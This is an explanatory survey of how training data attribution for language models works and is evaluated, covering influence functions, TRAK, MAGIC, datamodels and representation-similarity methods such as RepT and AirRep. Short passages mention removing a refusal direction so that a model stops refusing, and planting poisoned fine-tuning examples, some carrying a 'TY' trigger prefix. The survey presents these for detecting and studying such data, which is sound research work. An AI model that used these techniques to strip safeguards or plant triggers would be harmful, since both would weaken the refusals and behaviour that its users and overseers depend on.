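# How data attribution for language models is evaluated, and why tests built on ranking training examples do not fit attribution to internal representations

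## What data attribution asks, and three meanings of "representation-level"

Training data attribution estimates how much parts of a model's training data contributed to something the model does. Training adjusts a language model's millions or billions of numerical parameters until it predicts its training text well, but the finished parameters don't record what the model learned from each document. According to *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the natural question after a model produces a harmful reply, a copyrighted passage or a false claim is which training data made that output likely. Answering it can help people look for poisoned or mislabelled data, debug a model, or choose better data for the next one.

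Most attribution methods give each training example a single score. A newer group of methods works with the model's internal representations, the vectors it computes between receiving a prompt and producing an output. Tests designed for example scores may not suit these newer methods.

### The counterfactual question

The contribution of training data is usually defined counterfactually, as how the model's behaviour would differ if the data had been different. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) expresses this as the value that a metric, such as the loss on held-out text, would have taken if the same model had been trained on another dataset.

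A training example is one item of training data. In pretraining, it is typically a document or a fixed-length stretch of text. In fine-tuning, it is often a prompt with the desired response. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) studies 200 such pairs, half of which are harmful requests with responses that begin "I can't provide this." S denotes the whole training set, and z₁ to z_N denote its examples.

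The query is the prompt and output whose origin one wants to find, for example the prompt "The capital of Australia is" with the output "Canberra".

The output function f returns a single number from the model for that query. It might be the log-probability of "Canberra", the loss (the penalty that training is meant to reduce, which is large when the model gives the right text a low probability), or the difference between the log-probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney". Habibi and colleagues use the log-probability of "I can't" as a stand-in for refusal. The choice of f can change how much a training document appears to matter. For example, a document that lists Australian cities could raise the log-probabilities of both names by similar amounts, which would have a large effect on the log-probability of "Canberra" but little effect on the difference.

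Now write θ(S) for the parameters that come out of training on S. The effect of a subset R of the data on the query q is

f(q; θ(S)) − f(q; θ(S without R)),

where both models go through the same training procedure. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats this kind of difference, with the loss as f, as the natural ground truth, and adds that the loss version requires a known correct answer; without one, some quantity computed from the prediction alone has to stand in. *MAGIC* (2025) uses a slightly more general form in which every training example carries a weight, so that zero removes an example and one keeps it. Training followed by measurement then amounts to a function from N weights to one number, and attribution becomes the problem of approximating that function without running it.

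If R holds a single example, the difference is that example's leave-one-out effect. Suppose the log-probability of "Canberra" is −0.2 after training on everything and −0.9 after training without one encyclopedia article. The article's leave-one-out effect is then 0.7. Computing this effect for every example requires retraining N times, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out, which is impractical for a large training set. Training is also partly random, for example in the order of the data, so two runs on identical data produce different models. If f varies by 0.5 between such runs, a leave-one-out effect of 0.7 means little. Ley and colleagues warn that attribution methods can mistake this noise for the effect of an example.

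Many methods that avoid retraining rely on gradients. The gradient of f lists, for each parameter, the rate at which f changes as that parameter changes. If a parameter's entry is 3, raising the parameter by 0.001 raises f by about 0.003. Influence functions, the best-known family of such methods, combine the gradient of the query's output with the gradient of a training example's loss to estimate how the output would change if that example had slightly more weight in training.

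### From a query to a ranking

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, give the definition that much of the field works with. A data attribution method is a function τ that takes a query and a training set and returns N real numbers,

τ(q, S) = (τ₁, τ₂, …, τ_N),

where τᵢ is the importance of example zᵢ to the model's output on q. Any method of this form is an instance-level method. Sort the N numbers and the result is a ranking of the training examples.

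Turning scores into a ranking requires choosing whether to sort by signed or absolute value. Suppose four examples have scores 0.7, −0.4, 0.1 and 0, where a negative score means that the example pushed the output down. The second example ranks last by signed value but second by absolute value. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, note that both conventions are legitimate for gradient-based methods, since sorting by signed value finds the most helpful or most harmful examples, while sorting by absolute value finds the most influential in either direction. The result of a test that uses only the top of the list therefore depends on which convention the tester chose.

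Giving each example its own score also misses how examples act together. Park and colleagues observe that the vast majority of methods are additive, meaning that the importance of a group is the sum of its members' scores, and their own test, the linear datamodeling score, uses that sum. Suppose the training set holds two copies of the article on Canberra and no other source for the fact. Removing either copy changes almost nothing, so both leave-one-out effects are near zero, and so is their sum. But if both are removed, the model loses the fact. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* argues more generally that scoring examples singly and then picking the top of the list discards interactions between them. This limit comes from the format, however accurate the individual scores are.

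### Where the idea comes from

The question is older than neural networks. Statisticians who fit a regression have long wanted to know whether one odd observation is driving the result, and in 1977 R. Dennis Cook proposed a measure of it, now known as Cook's distance. Delete observation i, refit, add up the squared changes in all the fitted values, and divide by the number of coefficients p times the mean squared error s² of the original fit:

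Dᵢ = Σⱼ (ŷⱼ − ŷⱼ₍ᵢ₎)² / (p s²).

Here ŷⱼ is the fitted value for observation j with all the data, and ŷⱼ₍ᵢ₎ is the fitted value without observation i. Least squares doesn't require refitting, because the same number can be computed from the observation's residual (its distance from the fitted line) and its leverage (roughly, how unusual its inputs are). A related diagnostic, DFBETA, measures how much one coefficient changes when an observation is dropped, so it gives a number for every pair of observation and coefficient. So even in regression, one could measure an observation's effect on the model's predictions or on a part of the model itself.

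Park and colleagues trace the influence function formula to a 1982 book by Cook and Sanford Weisberg. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces leave-one-out attribution to the same book. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions to modern neural networks in 2017, where they are no longer exact. A statistician who doubts a deletion diagnostic can delete the point and refit the model quickly. With a large language model, the influence function is an approximation of uncertain quality, and checking it by retraining takes an enormous amount of compute, so evaluating attribution methods has become a subject of its own.

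### Hidden states, directions, probes and features

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, called the hidden state, for every token position at every layer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the hidden state as a summary of the token at that position and its context, from which the model computes a score for each possible output token. For example, the token "bank" has different hidden states in "river bank" and "savings bank".

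A direction is a fixed vector in the space of hidden states. To project a hidden state onto it, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the products, which gives one number. With the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the hidden state (2, 1), the number is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Real hidden states have far more than two entries, but the calculation is the same. Some directions correspond to a recognisable concept. Habibi and colleagues cite earlier work that found a direction for refusal in open models. Removing it from the hidden states stops the model from refusing, and adding it causes refusals.

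A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, trained to predict a property of the text from the hidden state alone. For example, one might fit a probe for tense to the hidden states from a thousand sentences, half of them in the past tense. The weights of a linear probe are a direction. Madsen and colleagues caution that a successful probe shows that the information can be decoded from the hidden state, not that the model uses it.

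Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds concepts without anyone choosing them beforehand. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild its input vector from a few active parts. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes a common design: an encoder turns the vector into a list of activations, a rule keeps only the largest ones, and a decoder reconstructs the vector from those. Each entry in the list is an SAE feature, with its own direction. The SAE that Habibi and colleagues apply to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has 12,288 features, of which 40 are active per token. One feature responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. Another is less specific, responding both to requests for conspiracy stories and to the task of extracting subject lines from corporate emails.

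Features thus differ from components of the model's architecture, such as single neurons or attention heads (the units that move information between token positions). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that features come from the interpreter's own training procedure, so an analysis based on them may be more meaningful but also depends on how the interpreter learned the dictionary.

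### Three things "representation-level" can mean

The term "representation-level" has no agreed meaning. Researchers apply it, or similar terms, to methods that use internal representations in quite different ways.

(a) The representation can be the basis for comparing training examples with the query. Schoenegger and Roth describe a method that runs the query and every training document through the model, takes the final layer's hidden state at the last token of each, and scores each document by the dot product of its vector with the query's. A variant averages the hidden states over all tokens. Both versions still score each of the N training examples and rank them by score. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) notes that gradient-based methods also take an inner product of two vectors, and differ only in which vectors they multiply. The rationale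 is different, however, because hidden-state methods use closeness to the query in place of the counterfactual. A document can be close to the query without having mattered, perhaps because hundreds of others taught the same thing. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks, and found low agreement between methods that draw on different sources of information. We therefore cannot assume that hidden-state similarity and gradient-based influence measure the same quantity, though this result does not show which scores are right.

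(b) The representation can be the target, the behaviour that the method explains. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss on a query with the projection of a hidden state on a concept direction, such as one for "evil" behaviour. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) takes a component of the model as its target. Its main case is the induction head, an attention head that makes B more likely when the sequence AB has occurred earlier and A has just appeared again. The output function measures how well the head does this over a set of probing texts instead of a single query. Both methods still score training examples and change only the output function f. The counterfactual question is still how the output, here the projection or the head's performance, would differ if the training data had been different.

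(c) The representation can be the unit of credit, meaning that it receives the score. This meaning covers a wider range of methods than (a) or (b). In a further analysis, Kowal and colleagues total the influence of the training data by SAE feature, which gives a list of themes such as conspiracy theories and criminality. Individual examples still have their own scores. Ley and colleagues build a language model whose final hidden state is a weighted sum of a few learned vectors, called prototypes, plus a remainder. Each active prototype adds a definite amount to the score of each candidate token, so credit for a prediction goes first to prototypes, which are linked to training text through the training contexts near each one.

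At the far end, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, speak of "attribution to representations" and mean something with no training examples in it at all. Their method scores neurons, attention heads or SAE features by how much the model's output depends on them. It does produce a ranking, but one of components. In the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, who sort methods by what receives the score, this is component attribution and not data attribution. (What they call feature attribution is a third thing again, since a "feature" there is a part of the input, such as a pixel or a token.)

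Methods do not always fit just one of these meanings. Habibi and colleagues fit a simple linear model that predicts refusal from 75 selected SAE features, then estimate how one training step on a given pair would shift each of the 75 weights. This gives each training pair 75 numbers, which a further formula combines into a single score. The single scores rank training pairs, so they belong under (b), but the feature-by-feature numbers are much closer to (c).

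Separating the three meanings matters because most existing tests start from N example scores or from the ranking. Some tests retrain the model on altered data, some check whether a method finds documents known to contain an answer, and some use the scores for a task such as filtering a dataset. Methods under (a) and (b) supply both scores and a ranking, although for (b) a tester has to measure the concept or the head where the test normally measures the loss. Methods under (c) may not produce an ordering of examples to check. Which existing tests can judge each of the three, and what could replace them where none can?

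## How methods give each training example a score

A test of attribution can reveal different things depending on how the method produced its scores. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sorts modern methods into three families. Gradient methods estimate how the output would change if an example's weight changed slightly. Retraining methods train the model on many subsets of the data and infer from the results what each example contributed. Similarity methods score an example by how closely it resembles the query.

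### The influence function

The influence function describes an idealised model, one that training has brought to the lowest point of its average loss. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z, J(θ) for the average loss over all N training examples, and θ* for the parameters that minimise J. Bae and colleagues derive the score by adding the term (ε/N) L(zₘ, θ) to J. A small positive ε gives example zₘ slightly more weight, while ε = −1 cancels the example's own term, which amounts to removing it. The best parameters now depend on ε, and a standard result of calculus, the implicit function theorem, gives the rate at which they move near ε = 0:

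dθ*/dε = −(1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ, θ*).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the example's loss. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which records how sharply the average loss curves in every direction. Following this rate in a straight line from ε = 0 to ε = −1 gives an estimate of how far the parameters would move without the example. The query's gradient ∇f converts that movement into a change in the output:

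(f without zₘ) − (f with zₘ) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ, θ*).

The training gradient gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a parameter change, which is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it curves sharply. The query gradient then measures how much that change affects the loss on the query.

Published versions of the score differ in sign, which reverses the ranking of training examples, and in scale, which does not change it. The leave-one-out effect subtracts in the opposite order, so its sign is flipped. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, also put a minus sign in front, because they score the effect of adding weight to an example instead of removing it. Bae and colleagues drop the factor 1/N from their score.

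We can check the formula by hand on a model whose only parameter, θ, is also its output. The training values are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each value z is ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so the model outputs 4. Without the 10 it would output 2, the mean of the other three, so removing the 10 changes the output by −2. In the influence function, the query gradient is 1, the Hessian is 1, and the gradient of the loss on the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The influence function therefore predicts a change of (1/4) × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5.

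The gap arises because the estimate uses a straight line to approximate a curve. With weight 1 + ε on the 10, the mean is (16 + 10ε)/(4 + ε). This curve has a slope of 1.5 at ε = 0 and gets steeper as ε falls towards −1, because the total weight shrinks from 4 to 3.

| Value removed | True change in output | Influence function's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +0.75 |
| 2 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
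| 3 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 10 | −2.00 | −1.50 |

Every prediction is three quarters of the true change, so the ranking is correct, and a test that compares only rankings could not detect the error. With a thousand training values, each prediction would be only 0.1% too small. The error grows again when many examples are removed at once. For example, removing both the 3 and the 10 changes the output by −2.5, but the two predictions add up to −1.25.

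Neural networks rarely meet the conditions behind the formula. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that the derivation assumes a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Real loss surfaces are often flat or curve downwards in some directions, and developers rarely train models to convergence. In a nearly flat direction, the second derivative is close to zero, and dividing by it can produce an enormous score. The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, changing H to H + λI. Ma and Nyarko note that a large λ keeps the calculation stable but biases the answer. In the four-number example, λ = 0.5 would move the prediction from −1.5 to −1, further from the true value.

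The formula also uses only the final parameters, a limitation that damping doesn't help with. Bae and colleagues give the example of a model trained on one dataset and then another, as language models usually are. The influence function treats the final parameters as optimal for both datasets, even if the second stage has overwritten part of what the model learned in the first.

### Making the Hessian manageable

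The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it too large to store or invert in practice. Influence function methods for language models therefore differ mainly in how they approximate the Hessian.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately and replaces the layer's curvature matrix with a product of two much smaller matrices. One (A) summarises the inputs to the layer, and the other (S) summarises the gradients at its outputs. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so inverting the large matrix only requires inverting the two small ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix has about 280 trillion entries, while the two factors together have about 34 million. The approximation ignores interactions between layers, and *From Reweighting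 to Rewriting* applies it only to the model's MLP layers (the fully connected layers between the attention layers). EK-FAC also approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix instead of the Hessian. Bae and colleagues prefer the Gauss–Newton matrix because it cannot have negative curvature when the loss is convex in the model's outputs.

EK-FAC makes the inverse affordable, but the method still needs a gradient for every training example, and these are as large as the model. LoGra, a method from 2024, shrinks them. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, describe how it compresses each layer's gradient matrix from both sides, using small auxiliary layers that it adds to the model. The score is then a product of two vectors,

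τᵢ = φ(q)ᵀ φ(zᵢ), where φ(z) is H^(−1/2) ∇L(z), computed on the compressed gradients and scaled to length one.

Splitting H⁻¹ into two equal factors lets a method process each training example once, store the resulting vector, and later score the example against any query with one dot product. In the experiments of *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, the stored vectors have 1,152 or 18,432 entries. At four bytes per entry, a million of the longer vectors take up about 74 gigabytes.

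Scaling the vectors changes what the score means. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) combines damped EK-FAC with a related normalisation, dividing by the size of the training gradient so that sentences with large gradients don't dominate. The resulting score favours sentences whose gradients point the same way as the query's, but it no longer estimates how much the output would change if the sentence were absent. In the four-number example, a gradient's direction is its sign, so scaling both gradients to length one would give the values 1, 2 and 3 identical scores.

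### TRAK's random projections

In 2023, Park and colleagues introduced TRAK, which avoids the network's Hessian in a different way. It replaces the network with a much simpler model for which good attribution formulas already exist. TRAK first treats the output as a linear function of the parameters near their final values, which turns a classifier into a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's gradients. Each gradient has one entry per parameter, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector of k entries. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, this compression approximately preserves the inner products between gradients with high probability.

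Write φ(q) for the query's projected gradient, Φ for the table whose N rows are the projected gradients of the training examples, and Q for a diagonal matrix whose entry for example i is one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The scores from one model are

τ(q) = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q.

The matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian, and because it is only k by k, inverting it takes little compute. Because of Q, an example that the model already predicts with near certainty gets a score close to zero. TRAK combines these quantities across several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, to reduce differences caused by random seeds. Finally, it moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets scores smaller than that amount in magnitude to exactly zero, so those examples can't be ranked against each other.

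The logistic-regression formula behind TRAK originally divided by one minus the example's leverage. Park and colleagues left out this denominator because it made little difference in their experiments, but it can matter for a small dataset. In the four-number example, each value has a leverage of 1/4, and dividing −1.5 by 3/4 gives −2, the exact answer.

TRAK's main attraction was that it needed little compute. Park and colleagues found that it predicted the outputs of retrained models about as well as the best retraining method while using, on average, less than a hundredth of the compute. Researchers have since built on the same idea of small stored gradients for language models, in methods such as LoGra and TrackStar. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) credits TrackStar with promising results on pretraining data.

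### Methods that follow the training run

TracIn, from 2020, drops the Hessian and looks at what happened during training. A gradient step on example zᵢ moves the parameters by −η ∇L(zᵢ), where η is the learning rate, and so changes the query's output by about −η ∇f(q)ᵀ ∇L(zᵢ). In practice one computes this product at a handful of saved checkpoints θ₁, θ₂, … and adds them up:

τᵢ = Σₖ ηₖ ∇f(q, θₖ)ᵀ ∇L(zᵢ, θₖ).

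If f is the loss on the query, a positive product means that training on the example lowered that loss. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) groups TracIn with LESS, a 2024 method that also scores examples by gradient similarity without a Hessian. LESS computes gradients only for a LoRA adapter, adjusts them for the optimiser, and compares them by cosine similarity. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers often train in place of the full model. Recent work often uses a simpler method. For example, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compares gradients by cosine similarity at the last checkpoint only, although the library it uses, Bergson, also offers EK-FAC.

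TracIn counts each step's immediate effect at full size, but later steps can undo it. Suppose we train the four-number model by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. Its curvature is 1, so each later step shrinks any disturbance to 90 per cent of its size, and after twenty steps about 12 per cent remains. In a network with many parameters, the corresponding factor for step k is the matrix I − ηₖHₖ. A method called unrolling calculates an example's effect on the final parameters by taking its gradient at each step where it appeared, multiplying that gradient by the factors for all later steps, and adding up the results. Unrolling doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, and it accounts for when an example appeared. However, its plain form requires storing every intermediate state of the training run, and in 2024 the largest model for which Bae and colleagues knew of an exact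 calculation had 300,000 parameters.

SOURCE, the method that Bae and colleagues propose, saves memory by dividing training into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature within each as if they stayed at their average values. The long product of factors then reduces to a formula. Along a direction with curvature σ, the influence function multiplies the training gradient by 1/σ. For a segment of K steps SOURCE uses

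(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the influence function and SOURCE agree where σ is 1. Where σ is 0.01, the influence function multiplies by 100 and SOURCE by about 9.5, because 100 steps are too few for the parameters to move far in such a flat direction. For an example from an early segment, SOURCE also shrinks the effect according to the curvature of later segments. With a single segment, the formula behaves much like a damped influence function and supplies a value for λ, which otherwise needs tuning by hand. The experiments cover models of up to 120 million parameters and use six checkpoints, so the standard version takes about six times as much compute as an influence function with the same EK-FAC approximation.

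MAGIC, from 2025, computes the gradient exactly instead of approximating it. Training is a long chain of arithmetic operations that starts from the examples' weights and ends at the model's output on a query, and if the procedure is smooth enough, one can differentiate through the whole chain. This gives the metagradient, a vector with one entry for each training example. Each entry is the exact rate at which the output changes with that example's weight. *MAGIC* computes the metagradient with an algorithm called REPLAY, which takes about as much compute as training itself, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. Because each query has its own metagradient, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* extends the approach to many queries with a matrix of every example's influence on each query.

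*MAGIC* predicts how one particular training run, with its starting parameters and data order fixed, would have ended with different data, whereas older methods predict the average over many possible runs. When experimenters deleted random 1 per cent subsets of the fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true losses, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Only the first step of MAGIC's calculation is exact. It then extrapolates in a straight line from the full dataset to the reduced one, as the influence function does.

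That success did not carry over to a longer run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models of 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. At 86 million parameters, the metagradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step as the calculation worked backwards through training. Over 30,518 steps, even the lower rate compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, while the largest number the standard 32-bit format can hold is about 3 × 10³⁸. Nearly 45 per cent of the scores overflowed. Clipping the metagradient kept the scores finite, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs. Over windows of 100 steps on the larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

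Lee and colleagues also trained on the same blocks of text with different seeds, batch sizes and optimisers. The rankings of individual blocks barely correlated between runs (at most 0.09), but patterns across whole data types, such as worked arithmetic examples, recurred. A ranking that is correct for one run may therefore be of little use for predicting what another run on the same data would learn from each block.

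Other variants keep roughly the same target but change where most of the computation happens. Ma and Nyarko consider a deployed model that must answer an attribution question for each of billions of user queries, perhaps to pay publishers. For each training example, they run one short simulation with slightly more weight on the example and another with slightly less, and store the resulting parameters. Each query then needs two forward passes per training example and no gradients. They tested this only on a digit classifier with 110,000 parameters. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* adjusts the model to make the query's output less likely, and in a second version more likely, then measures how the loss on each training example changes. It relies on a 2024 hypothesis that an output's influence on a training example mirrors the example's influence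 on the output, so it doesn't need to compute a gradient for every training example.

### Retraining on many subsets

Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, learn the scores from retrained models directly. One draws m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training data, trains a model on each, and records the output f(Sⱼ) for the query. A linear regression then looks for N scores β such that adding up the scores of the examples in a subset predicts that subset's output:

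minimise (1/m) Σⱼ (Σ_{i in Sⱼ} βᵢ − f(Sⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ |βᵢ|.

The last term pushes most scores to zero, since a prediction often depends on only a few examples. For the four-number model, suppose every subset holds two values. The mean of a pair is half of one value plus half of the other, so without the last term the regression fits perfectly with the scores 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 5. These are larger than the leave-one-out effects because each value counts for half of a model trained on two values but only a quarter of a model trained on four. Datamodel scores therefore depend on the size of the subsets used to estimate them.

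Park and colleagues regard datamodels as accurate but often impractical, because the regression may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models. Nobody can train that many large language models, but datamodels still provide a standard for judging methods that need less computation.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Data Shapley, from 2019, applies it to training data. An example's score is the change it causes when it joins the training set, averaged over all possible orders of adding the examples one at a time. The two identical articles on Canberra, whose leave-one-out effects are both near zero, each receive half the credit, because whichever joins first supplies the fact and each comes first in half of the orders. The number of orders grows very quickly with the size of the dataset, and even rough estimates require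 repeated retraining. According to *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, the later In-Run Data Shapley replaces the retraining with a Taylor expansion, a local approximation from derivatives, inside a single backward pass, so in practice it is a gradient-based method.

### Similarity of words and hidden states

BM25, a formula from search engines, compares the words of the query with those of each training document. For a document d it computes

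τ = Σ_t idf(t) · n(t) (k₁ + 1) / (n(t) + k₁ (1 − b + b · length(d) / average length)),

where the sum runs over the words t in the query, n(t) is the number of times t occurs in d, and idf(t) is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The constant k₁ limits the benefit of repeating a word, and b controls the penalty on long documents. For the query about Australia's capital, "Canberra" would count for far more than "the". No language model takes part in the calculation, so two models trained on the same documents get identical scores even if only one of them learned the fact. Researchers nevertheless use BM25 as a baseline, particularly in fact tracing.

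RepSim compares the query and each training example by the model's final-layer hidden states at the last token, h(q) and h(zᵢ), as in meaning (a), but uses the cosine cos(h(q), h(zᵢ)) instead of the dot product. This takes one forward pass per text and no gradients. Such scores have no connection to the counterfactual question, and Bae and colleagues point out that they also cannot identify harmful examples. A low or negative cosine shows only that the model represents the two texts differently, not that the training example lowered the output.

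Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, add some of the missing information with a method called RepT. Besides the hidden state, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state, which describes how the representation would have to change to make the target response more likely. RepT first picks a layer, usually the one whose hidden states differ most from those of the layer before it. At that layer it joins two vectors into one signature, the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and the gradient at the first token of the response:

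signature(z) = [h_last(z), g_first(z)], τᵢ = cos(signature(q), signature(zᵢ)).

The first half describes what the prompt contains, and the second describes the direction in which the response pulls. The cosine normalizes the two halves together, so the half with larger entries counts for more. In tests on three models, the combination did better than either half alone, and using all the tokens instead of these two gave worse results.

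In their main experiments, Li and colleagues planted bad examples in a fine-tuning set and checked whether RepT ranked them first for a query that showed the bad behaviour. With 250 harmful examples among 5,000, between 98 and 100 per cent of RepT's top hundred were harmful, depending on the model, against 43 to 56 per cent for LESS. In a second task, each poisoned example had the prefix "TY" and a response with altered sentiment. RepT again found nearly all of them. The gradient methods had at most 10 poisoned examples in their top hundred, about what random selection would give at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. In a third task, with planted factual errors, 88 to 98 per cent of RepT's top hundred were planted examples. RepT can therefore recognise examples of the same kind as the query, although in the second task they also share a visible marker with it. These tests do not measure how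 the model would have behaved without the planted examples.

A separate comparison of cost used Llama 2 models and the harmful examples.

| Model and fine-tuning | RepT: time, memory, precision at 100 | LESS: time, memory, precision at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, LoRA | 0.37 h, 14 KB, 0.999 | 0.56 h, 32 KB, 0.851 |
| 70 billion parameters, LoRA | 4.97 h, 64 KB, 0.985 | 4.76 h, 32 KB, 0.380 |
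| 7 billion parameters, all weights | 0.43 h, 14 KB, 0.998 | 140 h, 32 KB, 0.283 |

Li and colleagues describe RepT as the fastest and smallest method in every case, but in their own figures LESS is slightly faster on the 70-billion-parameter model and needs half the memory. RepT's large saving comes when developers fine-tune all the weights, because the size of a hidden state does not depend on how many weights they trained. The size of RepT's lead in precision is less certain, because LESS reaches 0.851 for the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA in this comparison, twice its 0.425 in the main comparison.

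### Encoders trained to imitate influence

RepSim and RepT use the model's hidden states unchanged, while *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* trains a representation for attribution. Its method, AirRep, starts with a small text encoder of 30 million parameters that normally places texts with similar meanings close together. The encoder's training data comes from fine-tuning a half-billion-parameter model 10,000 times, each time on a different subset of 1,000 examples, and measuring its loss on held-out queries. The encoder is then trained on pairs of subsets to give a higher score to whichever subset led to the lower loss. Training ignores pairs with nearly equal losses, since their order could be due to random variation in training, and gives more weight to pairs with larger differences, up to a limit.

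Learning from whole subsets requires a score for a group. Most methods would add up the individual scores. AirRep takes a weighted average instead. If sᵢ is the inner product of the query's vector and example i's vector, then

score of a group = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ, with αᵢ = e^|sᵢ| / Σⱼ e^|sⱼ|.

Two examples with inner products of 2 and 0 get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the group score is 1.76, whereas a plain average would give 1. Adding an exact copy of an example to a group of one leaves the score unchanged, whereas a sum would double it. The score for a single example is its inner product, sᵢ, so AirRep can rank the training set. However, a test that adds up these individual scores does not test AirRep's own prediction for the group.

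On four fine-tuning datasets, AirRep's average LDS, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results on random subsets, was 0.26. The best version of LoGra reached 0.18, and the untrained encoder 0.08. Training the encoder with plain averaging accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over the untrained version, and the weighted average for the rest. AirRep stores 384 numbers per example, 1/48 as many as that version of LoGra, and once trained it runs about 80 times faster. Producing the training signal takes the most compute. With a smaller training set, which was enough to beat a version of LoGra with shorter vectors, AirRep used less compute overall only after scoring about 475,000 examples, when both methods had used 5.6 GPU hours. The encoder also worked for models of up to 7 billion parameters without further training. But all of these experiments concern fine-tuning,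 and repeating pretraining 10,000 times to collect the same signal is infeasible.

Influcoder gets its training signal from gradients, which takes less compute than retraining. Kachler and colleagues compute LESS-style gradient cosines between a few hundred or more training examples and queries, then train an encoder to reproduce them. One part of the training loss rewards agreement across a whole batch of scores, and another focuses on the highest-scoring examples for each query. The trained encoder scores examples 35 times faster than LoGra does on the 4-billion-parameter target model, and 18 times faster than LoGra does on a smaller stand-in. In one toxicity-filtering task, it took about six minutes, including preparation, compared with 80 for LESS. They report that quality drops sharply on kinds of data that the encoder did not see in training. AirRep learns from measured effects of retraining,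 but Influcoder learns from gradient cosines that leave out the Hessian, so even an encoder that reproduced them perfectly would carry over any errors this omission causes.

All four methods are representation-level only in meaning (a), where a representation is the basis for comparison. AirRep and Influcoder take that representation from a separate encoder rather than from the language model. Given a query and 5,000 training examples, RepSim, RepT, AirRep and Influcoder each return 5,000 numbers, as an influence function does. The cosine or inner product adds up the contributions of all the entries in the two vectors, so the score doesn't show which entries, directions or features made them match. Two documents can both score 0.8 against a harmful reply, one because it shares the topic and the other because it shares the tone. RepT can also score individual tokens, and in one case it picked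 out "Na" in training texts that had taught a model the wrong symbol for silver. These token scores still attribute the model's behavior to words in the training data rather than to anything inside the model.

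## Testing scores by retraining the model

The most direct way to check an attribution score is to change the training data, retrain the model and compare the result with what the score predicted. Reading the top-ranked examples takes less work, but Park and colleagues consider it subjective and unreliable, since an example can resemble the query without having affected the model's output. Retraining tests differ in which examples they remove. Leave-one-out retraining removes one example at a time, the removal test removes the examples with the highest scores, and the linear datamodeling score (LDS) leaves out large random parts of the training set.

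### Leaving out one example

To run a leave-one-out test, we retrain the model without each of the N examples in turn and correlate the measured changes in the output with the attribution scores. Some researchers use Pearson correlation, which measures how well the points fit a straight line, and others use Spearman correlation, which compares only how the changes and the scores rank the examples. For the four-number model, both correlations are 1, because each influence-function prediction is exactly three quarters of the true change.

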